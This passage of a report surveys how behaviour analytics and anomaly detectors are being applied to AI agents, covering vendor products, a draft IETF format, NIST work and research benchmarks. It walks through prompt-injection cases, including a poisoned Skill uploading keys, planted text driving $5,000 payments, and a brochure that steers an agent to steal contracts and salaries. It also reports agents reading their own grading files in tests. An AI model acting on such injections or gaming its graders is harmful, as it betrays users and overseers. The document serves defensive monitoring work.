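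The breadth of an agent's work probably matters more for profiling than the fact that it is an agent. Yagubyan's scheduling runs were much more alike than the runs with vague requests, and the operator of a narrow agent has fewer legitimate actions to account for. A general assistant that uses an employee's account is likely to be harder to profile than the employee alone. But none of these studies measured people on the same scale, so the comparison between agents and employees is still based only on reasoning.

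### How security teams rate themselves

In November 2026, Pogorelec reported on an Abnormal AI survey that asked security professionals how well their organisations could establish and maintain baselines for AI agents. Nearly half said "not at all effective", while about two in five said very or extremely effective. Abnormal AI (2026) put the first figure at 46%. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* gives 43.6% for what appears to be the same result, and reports that the survey covered 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

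Abnormal AI sells behavioural security software, including products for controlling a company's AI, so it benefits if customers think they have a problem with baselines. The answers are also opinions that nobody checked against the respondents' actual detection rates. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) describes the 46% as "unable" to establish safe baselines, but a low self-rating can't support a claim that firm.

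Even so, only about one respondent in seven fell between the two extremes. Organisations with a few narrow agents may find the job manageable while those with general assistants do not, but the published results don't break the answers down by type of agent. Some respondents may also have had older kinds of software in mind. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, which include backup accounts and other predictable programs, than from people. Only about half said they maintained baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for user logins.

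Patricia Titus, Abnormal's field chief information security officer, blamed poor record-keeping more than the agents' behaviour. She told IT Brew that companies often lack a good inventory of their agents because they deployed them before security controls were in place. She recommends identifying every agent and giving each an owner to define its normal behaviour and help set its limits.

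## How is behaviour analytics being extended to AI agents?

An inventory lists a company's agents. To build baselines for them, the company also needs records of what each agent does, for whom and as part of which task. Security vendors have been adapting their UEBA products to such records since 2025, but the records differ widely between AI platforms.

### What to record

Suppose a marketing team uses an agent to summarise internal documents. A conventional log might record only a service account name, a file name and a time, which is considerably less than a detector or an investigator would need.

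| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity and version | Summary agent, with the versions of its model and instructions | Choosing the right baseline |
| The person it acts for | The marketing manager | Separating her actions from the agent's |
| The task | Summarise this week's product notes | Comparing the run with others like it |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | Read "launch-plan" from the product repository, successfully | Noticing unfamiliar files or recipients |
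| Data volumes | Six documents read, one page written | Noticing bulk copying |
| Any agents it starts | A translation agent | Tracing an action back to the original request |

The origin of the agent's inputs matters too. If an agent contacts an unfamiliar server just after it reads an email from outside the company, the email may contain a prompt injection. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists tracking prompts and data sources as one of five areas that a possible NIST project could explore. Two others are linking an agent's actions to its own identity and linking the agent to a specific user.

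Even an agent's identity can be difficult to record, because one agent may use several credentials. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from July 2026, gives the example of an agent that appears as "API_KEY_12345" in a code repository, as "svc-agent-bot" in a database and under an email address when it sends a message. The detector needs a record that links these identities, just as it does for an employee with several usernames.

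### Watching from inside and outside

Most traces come from the agent's harness. A trace can include the task and the model's stated reasoning, which no other record contains. But a trace usually records each tool call as a single step, so if the agent runs a script, the trace may include the script's name but nothing about what it did.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes software that observes an agent from outside. The software runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls made by the agent and by every program it starts. System calls are the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server.

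In one of their examples, an agent has a Skill for checking academic citations, which includes its own scripts. An attacker adds a line telling the agent to refresh a cache before it reports its results. The script that supposedly refreshes the cache uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server, then runs the citation check as expected. The trace contains one successful command, but the system calls show a program opening the key file and connecting to the attacker's server.

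AgentSpy analyses the system calls in two ways. The first resembles a baseline: it compares several runs of the same task. For each run, it counts the commands, files and outside servers that the agent used, then converts the counts into shares. For each of the three types, it calculates:

similarity = sum of the smaller shares / sum of the larger shares

Suppose one run makes ten connections to a library catalogue and two to a search engine, giving shares of 5/6 and 1/6. If another run splits its connections equally between the two, the similarity is (1/2 + 1/6) / (5/6 + 1/2), or 0.5. AgentSpy then averages the similarities for commands, files and servers.

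Because the formula uses shares, a run with 20 connections to the catalogue and four to the search engine would have a similarity of 1 to the first run. That suits Bühler and colleagues, who wanted to see whether an agent approached a task consistently. A security team would need a separate test for volume, since an agent that copied ten times as much as usual from the same places could look unchanged.

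The researchers tested the measure on 77 tasks with three models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, sets of three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.30 for sets that included runs of a different task. Across all three models, the same-task sets scored higher in 92.2% of comparisons. This was a fairly easy test, because they chose the other task to be as different as possible. A hijacked run that still does most of its normal work would be harder to detect.

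The records also showed unexpected behaviour in successful runs. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test of the final result. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting a service the agent didn't need. In six, the agent had read the files used to grade it. A company that learns "normal" from successful runs could therefore build unwanted behaviour into its baseline.

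AgentSpy's other analysis applies fixed rules to four kinds of activity: reading secrets, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting servers not on an approved list. In a small test with five planted attacks, the agent carried out the malicious instructions in 18 runs, and the rules caught 14. They raised no alerts in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved the same attack, which added the attacker's address to a code project's settings but had not yet sent anything there. The change was inside the workspace, where the rules allow the agent to write.

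System calls recorded from outside the agent can't show who requested the work or whether it made sense for the task. A company can also record them only on a machine it controls, which normally excludes agents that run on an AI provider's servers. When it can record them, it can compare them with the agent's trace. A script that contacts a server that doesn't appear in the trace is worth investigating, even if the agent has no baseline yet.

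### A proposed common format

If every agent platform produces a different kind of record, each security product needs separate software to read each one. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format and procedures for using it, from recording an action to withdrawing trust in an agent. Raza Sharif, who works for the security company CyberSecAI, describes the proposal as an equivalent of UEBA for agents.

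#### Events and signatures

Each action produces a structured record, called an event, with ten mandatory fields. These include the agent's identifier, the environment it runs in, the time, a sequence number, the type of action and a section for details. The details of a tool call can include the tool's name, its arguments, how long it took and whether the system allowed it. There are separate categories for payments, for starting other agents and for changes to the agent's software or model.

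The mandatory fields don't include the task or the person the agent acts for. Software could put both in the details section but doesn't have to, so a product could follow the format and still leave out the information needed to tell an email in a scheduling run from one in an invoice run.

The agent or its host then signs the event. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. If an attacker changes the recipient in a signed record, the check fails. The system that collects the events must reject any without a valid signature and use a registry to link the signing key to the agent or its host.

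Each event also contains a hash of the previous event, a short code calculated from that event's contents. If someone deletes event 500, the hash in event 501 no longer matches the event before it, and the sequence numbers skip from 499 to 501.

Signatures and hashes protect a record after the software creates it, but they can't show that the record was true or complete. If the harness records the citation script but not the files it opened, the signed record will omit those files too. An attacker who controls the host and its key can also sign false events.

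#### Baselines and peer groups

Sharif requires the software to compare each agent's new activity with two baselines, one for recent behaviour and one for longer-term behaviour, and recommends windows of 24 hours and 90 days. Like SRI's trend test, the longer baseline helps against a patient thief. A large difference between the two baselines can also trigger an alert. The protection is weaker if the thief can wait longer than 90 days.

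A baseline contains at least the rate of events, the mix of categories, the number of different tools, the cost per task, the concentration of payments among recipients, the agent's peer groups and, where relevant, its working hours. The Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the recipients' shares, can measure concentration. An agent that pays only one supplier scores 1, and one that divides its payments equally among ten scores 0.1.

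This minimum leaves out which files an agent reads and how much data it moves. A product can add them, but one that covers only the minimum might miss a document agent using its normal reading tool on an unfamiliar repository.

An authority that the company trusts signs the list of agents in each peer group, so an agent can't falsely claim to belong to a group with looser standards. Companies may also exchange signed baselines so that an agent keeps its history when it moves to another environment. That history may no longer apply if the new environment gives the agent different tools or work.

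#### Scores, rules and revocation

The software gives every event a deviation score between 0 and 1, based on the event rate, the category, the choice of tool and a comparison with the peer group. Sharif lets each product set its own weights for these factors, so a score of 0.8 from one vendor may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. Detection rules also cover known attack patterns that span several events, such as an agent suddenly starting many other agents. Each rule includes a severity and a recommended response.

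In one of Sharif's examples, a shopping agent averages eight events a minute, typically pays around $40, and makes 95% of its payments through the payment company Stripe. A prompt injection then makes it attempt 15 payments of $5,000 each in 30 seconds, to a new recipient and through a service it rarely uses. The unusual service and new recipient raise the score, while rules detect the burst of activity and the sudden concentration on payments. The software issues a high-severity alert and recommends suspending the agent.

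The example is an illustration, not a test, and almost any monitoring should catch an attack this crude. A single $45 payment to a new recipient through Stripe would be much harder to distinguish from a sale. Oddly, neither the detection steps nor the minimum baseline uses the size of the payments.

Once someone confirms that an agent is misbehaving, the registry issues a signed revocation that names the agent's key, the reason and the time it takes effect. The revocation also covers every agent that the misbehaving agent started. But it works only on systems that check the registry. Sharif allows these systems to keep a local copy of the registry's information for up to 24 hours in critical uses and seven days in others, so some could keep trusting a revoked agent for that long.

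#### What changed in the second version

Sharif published version 00 on 15 April 2026 and version 01 on 26 August. Version 01 changed only the publication and expiry dates and Sharif's email address. It still leaves out the exact format for exchanging baselines, with a note that it was omitted "for the -00 draft".

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the organisation behind many internet standards. It expires after six months unless the author renews it. The IETF lists version 00 as an individual submission with no publication stream, so it had no formal backing. Sharif seeks only "informational" status, so the proposal would not become a standard even if the IETF published it as a finished document. It relies on Sharif's companion drafts for matters such as agent identity, and it reports no tests of the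 complete system.

### What Exabeam has released

Exabeam has published more detail about its agent products than many competitors give in their announcements. Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage* dates Exabeam's first integration, with the Google service now called Gemini Enterprise, to September 2025. A release in January 2026 added a single timeline for investigating AI activity and an assessment of how well a company is prepared. Steve Wilson, Exabeam's chief AI and product officer, claimed that the company was the first to apply UEBA to AI agents. The article repeats much of the wording of Exabeam's press release (2026), so it isn't independent evidence for that claim.

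In April, Exabeam announced monitoring for ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini. According to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026), the software builds baselines for users and their agents from outbound activity and the number of requests, tool calls, web sessions and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Exabeam said its new functions together covered all the ways attackers could target agents.

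The company's own white paper, published three months later, separates functions that customers can use from others still in development, so it doesn't support such a broad claim.

| Function | Status in July 2026, according to Exabeam |
|---|---|
| Alerts when a user first uses an agent's tool, or first creates or shares an agent | Available |
| Alerts on unusual numbers of AI requests or tokens | Available |
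| Detection of attempted prompt injection and violations of an AI platform's safety controls | Available |
| Existing UEBA rules for agents that have their own user accounts | Available |
| Software to record the prompts, tool calls and credentials of a company's custom agents | In development |
| Linking several credentials to one agent | In research and development |
| Distinguishing an agent's behaviour from a person's | In development |

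Several of the available alerts are about how a person uses an AI service. A sudden increase in a clerk's ChatGPT requests may mean that someone has stolen her account, but it doesn't help much in judging whether an agent with access to the payroll database is doing its job properly.

In Exabeam's account of a hijacked code-review agent, the software can already flag unusual tools or a jump in token use. Detecting that the agent approved a change without first analysing the code would require the recording software that is still in development. Credential linking is also needed to establish which agent used a stolen key.

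Most baselines take about 14 days to build, though some rules need 7 or 28 days and others work immediately. An agent that exists for only a few hours is gone before a baseline can be built, so only the rules that work immediately apply to it. Exabeam acknowledges this gap, along with weak coverage of agents that use several credentials, self-hosted models, and systems that produce no logs.

The same paper claims that baselines apply "immediately" when an agent has its own user account. This contradicts its explanation of the learning period, during which anomaly tests that need a mature baseline stay off while the software collects enough activity. A user account allows activity to be attributed to the agent, but the agent still starts without a history.

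### What the AI platforms make visible

A security product can monitor an agent on someone else's platform only through the records that the platform provides. Exabeam's description, written from the point of view of a company that buys or collects such data, shows large differences in July 2026:

- **ChatGPT** offers business customers a compliance interface with conversations, the user's email address, the model, token counts and tool calls.
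- **Gemini Enterprise** sends a stream of events, but the conversation data doesn't consistently identify the user by default.
- **Microsoft Copilot** has no comprehensive interface for activity records. Exabeam can detect some behaviour by custom agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, but it sees only part of what Copilot itself does.

An April announcement that lists all three products together could therefore give a buyer the wrong impression, because the same test for an unusual number of requests can point to a specific employee in ChatGPT but fail to in Gemini.

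Microsoft was also previewing Entra Agent ID, which gives agents identities in the company's directory service. Exabeam expects it to supply better information about logins and ownership. That would help with one of the hardest problems in the records, though the preview does not yet establish how well it works.

### Securonix and a second meaning of AEBA

Securonix, another SIEM vendor, uses AEBA to mean "Agent and Entity Behaviour Analytics", a product category that shares only its name with Sharif's format. According to Securonix's *AEBA*, the company looks for abnormal agent behaviour, suspicious interactions between people and agents, and unusual tool calls. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Securonix expands SIEM with Sentinel & AI risk tools* that the company added functions in August 2026 under the name Governed AI Agent Detection and Response.

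The company's chief product officer, Simon Hunt, gives a slightly longer list of signals in an opinion article: the amount of data an agent retrieves, the repositories it opens, the tools and applications it uses, the people it deals with and its working hours. These are sensible things to measure, but the article doesn't cover how the software calculates its scores, how long it needs to learn or which platforms supply the data. A buyer would have to ask about these before comparing the software with another product.

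Neither company gives a measured recall or false positive rate in its descriptions of these signals. A documented alert on unfamiliar tools shows what the software is supposed to do, but not how often it would find a hijacked agent.

### A document agent from first run to alert

Hunt gives the example of an agent that reads a few documents and prepares summaries for one team. The numbers and events below are invented to show how the parts would work together.

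**Before the first run**, the company gives the agent its own account and records who owns it, what it is for and which two repositories it needs (product and marketing). The agent can also open the legal and payroll repositories because someone gave it the same broad read access as the staff who manage the document system.

The agent makes 20 runs a day. In the first two weeks, some alerts already work, such as the one for a user's first use of an agent tool. An analyst checks that alert and confirms that the marketing manager meant to use the tool. The anomaly tests that need a baseline stay off, so if an attacker hijacks the agent on day three, the company has to rely on fixed rules to detect it.

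After 14 days, the system has a mature baseline of 280 runs. The agent reads an average of six documents a run, with a standard deviation of two, and has accessed only two repositories. It uses three tools: one to search, one to read and one to save a summary.

On day 23, the agent makes an unusual run, reading 31 documents, 25 of them from the legal and payroll repositories. The document count has a z-score of (31 − 6) / 2, or 12.5. The system gives the document count a weight of 0.50 and the unfamiliar repositories a weight of 0.45. Under the formula in Canale's simulation, the combined risk is 1 − (0.50 × 0.55), or about 0.73. The system raises an alert because this risk is above the limit of 0.7 and comes from two different signals.

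Hunt points out that a change like this could come from misuse, a compromised agent, an altered configuration or a legitimate new use. The analyst can work through the records in order:

1. **The request.** The marketing manager asked for the usual weekly summary, which doesn't require contracts or salaries.
2. **Recent changes.** The owner hasn't edited the instructions, and the model version is the same as the day before.
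3. **The trace.** Just before the agent opened the first contract, it read a supplier's brochure. Hidden text in the brochure told it to collect prices from other suppliers' contracts and look for salary data.
4. **The outside record.** After saving the summary, the agent's machine uploaded a file to an unfamiliar address.
5. **Related activity.** The agent had not started any others, and nobody else had used its credentials.

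The analyst suspends the agent, replaces its credentials and checks whether other agents have read the brochure. The alert limited the damage, but the agent had already read the documents and sent the file. Removing its access to the legal and payroll repositories at the start would have stopped this theft without any baseline.

The same alert could have had a harmless cause, such as the legal team starting to use the agent that morning. In that case, the request would have come from a lawyer, and the trace would have shown no planted instructions and no upload. The analyst could then approve the new use and have the system build a separate baseline for it, because adding the legal team's runs to the marketing baseline would make future access to the contracts look normal for both teams.

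Each missing record would make the investigation harder. If three agents shared one account, 31 documents might not be unusual for that account. Without a record of the task, the analyst would have to ask the manager what she had wanted. If the log listed tools but not repositories, the agent would appear to have done nothing new, because it used the same search, reading and saving tools as usual.

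Hunt recommends that a person approve actions with serious consequences. This seems reasonable for suspending an agent that handles customer payments, because a false alarm could stop the company's sales. For a summary agent, an automatic pause would disrupt little and could interrupt the theft before the upload. The company could decide for each agent, before any alert arrives, whether a pause needs approval.

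### What NIST has recommended

In August 2025, NIST proposed a series of control overlays for AI systems. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of technology. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Campus Technology, 2025) reports that the plans covered both single agents and groups of agents, and NIST's project page also lists these as separate proposed uses.

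In February 2026, Booth and colleagues published a NIST concept paper on agents' identities and permissions. NIST asked the public how agents could "log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", how to connect those actions to a person's authorisation, and how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It did not prescribe a log format or a learning period for baselines. Behaviour analytics depends on knowing which agent acted and with whose authority, which is the subject of the paper.

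Recording intent could also be misleading, because Kang and Hsu's tests suggested that an agent's account of itself is weak evidence. The company should record the agent's explanation separately from the assigned task and from independent evidence of what happened.

A month later, NIST (2026) published a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a review of research. It describes unsolved problems and repeated calls for more guidance on methods, including incident monitoring. NIST calls monitoring after deployment "a crucial practice", but the report covers AI systems in general and mainly sets an agenda for further work.

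By November 2026, NIST had released a summary of the comments on the February paper and was still collecting more. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence", still described the work as a potential project. Booth and colleagues expect the project, if it goes ahead, to produce a practical guide with examples built from commercial products.

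In the meantime, NIST's most direct advice is to use existing identity standards. In a post drawing on the public comments, NIST argues that many of the weaknesses in agent deployments have troubled identity management for decades. A company can give each agent its own account and narrow permissions without waiting for a new standard. Both steps would also give a behavioural detector cleaner records to learn from.

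## How accurately does it detect agents that were hijacked or went wrong?

An AI agent can cause harm in several ways, and a detector that finds one may miss the others. The invoice agent from the earlier examples might email the supplier list to an attacker after a prompt injection. Without any attacker, it might pay the wrong supplier or look up the same order number forty times. It might also exceed its authority if the clerk tells it to hurry, approving a payment that needs a manager's approval.

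*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies, nine of which are about detecting anomalies in agents' behaviour. Five of the nine looked for safety risks, two for failed runs and two for both. The survey has no separate category for agents that exceed their authority, but it points out that logs can be detailed about operations and incomplete about permissions. In such a log, a payment looks the same whether or not the agent had permission to approve it.

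### Learned templates of normal runs

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applies a baseline to an agent by learning a template of its normal runs and checking each new run against it. It needs only the order of the tool calls and their inputs and outputs, which a company can record at the gateway between the agent and its tools.

The main example for TraceAegis is a clinic agent that reads a patient's symptoms, recommends departments and fetches a checklist from each. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may contact orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis compares many normal runs to work out which tools have a fixed order and which can be used in any order. It then splits the runs into short units, such as reading the symptoms, matching them to a department and fetching that department's checklist. A language model summarises the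 conditions under which each unit normally occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis first checks the order of steps in a new run, which fails if the agent fetches a checklist before reading the symptoms. If the order is familiar, TraceAegis then checks the conditions, and the run fails if it sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

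The researchers tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, the clinic agent and a procurement agent for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half the abnormal runs contained unfamiliar sequences of calls, caused by abnormal requests or malicious tool responses. The other half followed familiar sequences with small changes that made them inconsistent. The test mixes hijacked agents with agents that made mistakes. Some abnormal requests may also have asked for things outside the agent's job, but the results don't separate these.

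With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis found 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic runs, with 96.7% precision. The same model without a template found 233, with 94.0% precision. On the procurement agent, the best version found 93% of abnormal runs, compared with 49% for the same model on its own.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) cites TraceAegis as achieving an F1 above 0.94, but TraceAegis did so in only three of ten combinations of agent and language model, all on the clinic agent. The ten scores ranged from 0.739 to 0.965.

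Precision also looks better in this test than it would in a company, where a smaller share of runs would be abnormal. The published figures imply that half the test runs were abnormal, and that TraceAegis wrongly flagged 10 of 300 normal clinic runs (3.3%) and 18 of 300 normal procurement runs (6%). The procurement model on its own wrongly flagged only about 7. The template found many more abnormal runs but also raised more false alarms.

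The main drawback of TraceAegis is that every agent needs its own template, built from runs that someone has confirmed are normal. The tests used the same agents that supplied the templates, so the scores don't measure how well TraceAegis would work after an agent's tools or model changed.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to look for software vulnerabilities. The company's red team hid instructions in a configuration file that the agent would read. In one case, these made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 attacks that altered the sequence of steps. This is better evidence than a simulation because the agent was in real use. But the researchers call the 94.3% result "accuracy" when it is recall, the share of attacks detected, and they don't report how many ordinary runs TraceAegis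 wrongly flagged.

### A model that judges the whole trace

A template describes one agent. An alternative is to train a language model to recognise faulty runs in general and have it read each trace. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this to find errors rather than attacks.

The TrajBench dataset has 63,484 traces from 13 tasks in five areas, including mathematics, programming and web navigation. Half are successful runs from an existing collection. To produce the other half, the researchers changed one step in a successful run and had a language model write the rest. Some changes made the agent fail, for example through an invalid tool call. Others added a loop or a pointless detour. In the remaining cases, the agent carried on when the task was impossible or already finished.

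The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to detect faulty traces and identify which step went wrong. They compared the model before and after this training, using traces that neither version had been trained on.

| Measure | Untrained Qwen3-4B | TrajAD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 79.1% | 82.9% |
| Recall | 69.0% | 82.5% |
| Found and described the faulty step | 5.5% | 53.8% |

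TrajAD's biggest advantage was in locating the error. In one published example, a household agent cleans the same object twice. TrajAD flagged the repetition, but the untrained model missed it because the agent still reached its goal.

Training TrajAD took a single high-end graphics processor, and a larger version of the model did no better. It is harder to judge how much computing power TrajAD needs in use. It is designed to check an agent every few steps, so a company would have to run a second language model alongside each agent. If the precision and recall figures refer to faulty traces, TrajAD wrongly flags about 17% of normal ones. Checking repeatedly during a run would give it more chances to raise a false alarm.

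Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the detector without the simulated household tasks, then tested it on them. It detected faulty runs almost as well as a version trained on those tasks, but located the error less often (38% compared with 53%). This is encouraging for companies whose agents take on new work. However, the same procedure produced the faulty runs in all five areas, so the detector may have learned to recognise text written by the model that completed those runs, which would not help it detect a real agent's mistakes.

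### Call patterns compared with content

TraceAegis and TrajAD both use the content of an agent's tool calls, which many company logs leave out. Zavrak measured how much worse a detector performs when it can't read what the agent sent to a tool and what the tool returned.

The study covers calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Zavrak represented each run as a graph of its calls, with lines between consecutive calls and between any two where text from one tool's response turned up in a later request. The detectors then received one of two descriptions of each call:

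- Call patterns consisted of the tool's name, the length of its response and a number calculated from the request. The number can show that two requests differ but not what either means.
- Content consisted of two embeddings, one for the request and one for the response. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts have similar lists.

The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. Zavrak used 605 harmless runs and 3,797 attacked ones. In 82% of the attacks, the attacker changed both the agent's request and the tool's response. The rest changed only one of them. These attacks overlap with prompt injection, but a false response can also mislead an agent without containing any instructions. The dataset has no category for agents that simply make mistakes or exceed their authority.

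Zavrak's main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked run a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On tasks new to the detector, a neural network called GraphSAGE scored 0.640 with call patterns and 0.917 with content. The call-pattern score varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.106.

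The difference makes sense because an agent still calls the same tools in the same order if an attacker changes the file path in a request. The call pattern contains no information about what the new path means.

### Familiar tasks can inflate the score

Zavrak's results also depended heavily on how the runs were split between training and testing. A random split puts runs of the same task in both sets. The stricter split keeps all runs of a task in the same set, so the detector is tested only on tasks it has never seen. The next table gives AUROC for another neural network, GAT, under both splits.

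| What the detector could use | Random split | New tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Call patterns | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 |

When runs are split randomly between training and test data, call patterns look almost as useful as content does on new tasks. Much of this success came from detectors memorising tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so if most training runs of a particular alarm task were attacks, a detector could learn to treat that task's combination of tools as a warning sign.

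Memorising which tasks the researchers attacked does not help a detector recognise a company's own attackers, who can choose any task. The random split is therefore no more realistic for narrow agents, such as an invoice agent that repeats the same task every day. A baseline of such an agent's normal requests would be useful, but this experiment did not test one.

### Simple models did best

Zavrak also tried simpler methods on the content of new tasks. Random Forest averages the answers of many decision trees, and XGBoost builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Both received only the average and the highest value of each number in the embeddings across the whole run, without the links between calls.

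| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random Forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| GraphSAGE | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Neural network without the graph | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |

The graph therefore added little on this dataset. The software needs little computing power, because it uses only a small model to calculate the embeddings and no large language model to judge the run. Zavrak ran the experiments on a modest graphics processor in Google's Colab service. The detector works only after a run has finished, so it can help with an investigation but can't stop the attack.

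XGBoost's false positive rate of 7.1% is also uncertain, because it corresponds to only eight or nine false alarms per test. There were 605 harmless runs in total, and a fifth of the tasks were held back for testing, so each test contained about 120 harmless runs.

### Attacks that content did not reveal

Content was much less useful when the attacker changed only the agent's request. In one of Zavrak's tests, GraphSAGE found 87% of attacks that changed both the request and the response, 82% of those that changed only the response, and 37% of those that changed only the request. The last group had only 57 attacks, so the 37% figure is approximate.

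This is a serious weakness for an agent that handles payments. If an attacker replaces one bank account number with another, the request means almost the same, and its embedding may hardly change. A fixed rule that checks the number against the supplier database would be a better defence.

The detectors also did worse on ATBench, a more varied dataset with 2,084 tools and about equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs. Its attacks include prompt injection, malicious tools and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The best detector, a Random Forest, had an AUROC of 0.784. It found 61% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 21% of safe ones, even though Zavrak used the easier random split. Most of these runs were very short, so the detector had little data to work with.

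Even the better results on RAS-Eval could be too high. The harmless runs came from eight language models, but every attacked run came from one, GLM-4-Flash, so a detector that reads content could partly rely on that model's writing style. Zavrak found that call patterns could not identify the model, but the text still might.

### When call patterns do reveal a hijack

Hijacks are hard to detect from call patterns in RAS-Eval because its attacks mostly leave the choice of tools unchanged. In other attacks, a hijacked agent may take extra steps, such as opening a contact list and sending an email. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors on two datasets with attacks of this kind. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic traces from agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, programming and medical tasks. AgentDojo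 contains recorded runs in which real models faced planted instructions.

The table gives AUROC for detectors that trained and tested on the same dataset. The AgentDojo results are for new tasks.

| Detector | AgentDrift | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as run length and variety of tools | 0.830 | 0.741 |
| Sequence of tools plus general behaviour | 0.936 | 0.840 |
| Full text of every step | 0.999 | 0.996 |

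Call patterns were much more useful in AgentDojo than in RAS-Eval. Content still did best, but partly because the detector had effectively learned a signature. Five fixed phrases from the planted instructions appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and in no harmless ones, and a simple rule that searched for those phrases achieved an AUROC of 0.998.

AgentDrift also contained accidental clues to which traces were attacked. The text "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training traces but only 5% of attacked ones. Removing the digits barely changed the result, because the text contained many other signs of how the researchers had generated it.

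These results support having detectors read content, but they don't support the near-perfect scores. A useful detector would need to detect when an email to an outside address doesn't fit the task, even if the attacker's wording is new.

### Detectors that have seen no attacks

Zavrak's detectors and most of those that Abbasi and colleagues trained learned from labelled attacks, which UEBA usually has to do without.

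*AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) compared the two approaches on screens that agents create for users. An attacked screen might have a "View invoice" button that deletes the account, or a chart that displays private salary data. The researchers generated 3,000 harmless screen descriptions and altered others to make 1,000 malicious ones. They measured 18 features of each, such as the number of buttons and whether a harmless label hid a risky action. The test set had 600 harmless and 200 malicious screens.

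- A Random Forest that had trained on labelled attacks found 148 malicious screens, with 3 false alarms.
- An autoencoder found 147, with 39 false alarms. This neural network learned to compress and rebuild harmless descriptions, then flagged any that it rebuilt badly.
- An Isolation Forest, which used no labels, found 87, with about 28 false alarms.

The autoencoder found most of these attacks without being trained on any, but it raised 13 times as many false alarms as the Random Forest. Most of the missed attacks changed one or two details. The Random Forest caught every screen that an attacker had flooded with extra components, but it often missed a single misleading button among twenty normal ones. Uddin and Hajira stress that all the data are synthetic and that they did not test against attackers who try to avoid detection.

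Zavrak tried a compromise, training a neural network first on harmless runs and then on labelled attacks. Training on harmless runs first brought no reliable benefit. Without that first step, training with a tenth of the labels reached an AUROC of 0.800 on RAS-Eval, compared with 0.944 with all of them. A tenth was still about 350 labelled runs, most of them attacks, far more than a typical company could supply.

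### New tools and new surroundings

Companies often give agents new tools, so Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from detectors trained on AgentDrift. The sequence detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless runs when every name was visible and 73.7% when none were. Once about half the names were hidden, it no longer outperformed simpler methods.

The detector represented every unfamiliar tool with the same placeholder, but that placeholder never appeared in its training data, so it never learned how to treat it. The researchers largely fixed this by hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training. The false positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, although the detector still ranked attacks less accurately without the names. A company can easily make the same change to its own detector.

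The detectors had much more trouble with different agents. Every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, which is about chance. The same methods worked when trained on AgentDojo itself. The two datasets differ in their tools, their attacks and even their definition of a successful attack, so this is a severe test. But a company that buys a ready-made detector also has tools and tasks that the detector's developer has never seen.

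### A monitor that asks about the user's goal

Abbasi and colleagues found one method that did transfer: AlignmentCheck, part of LlamaFirewall, a set of security tools that Meta has released. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts it to check whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. AlignmentCheck isn't trained on either dataset and doesn't need a baseline.

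On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of about 0.93 with both Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but its false alarm rate was much higher with Llama. It flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones with Llama, compared with 88% and 3.8% with Claude.

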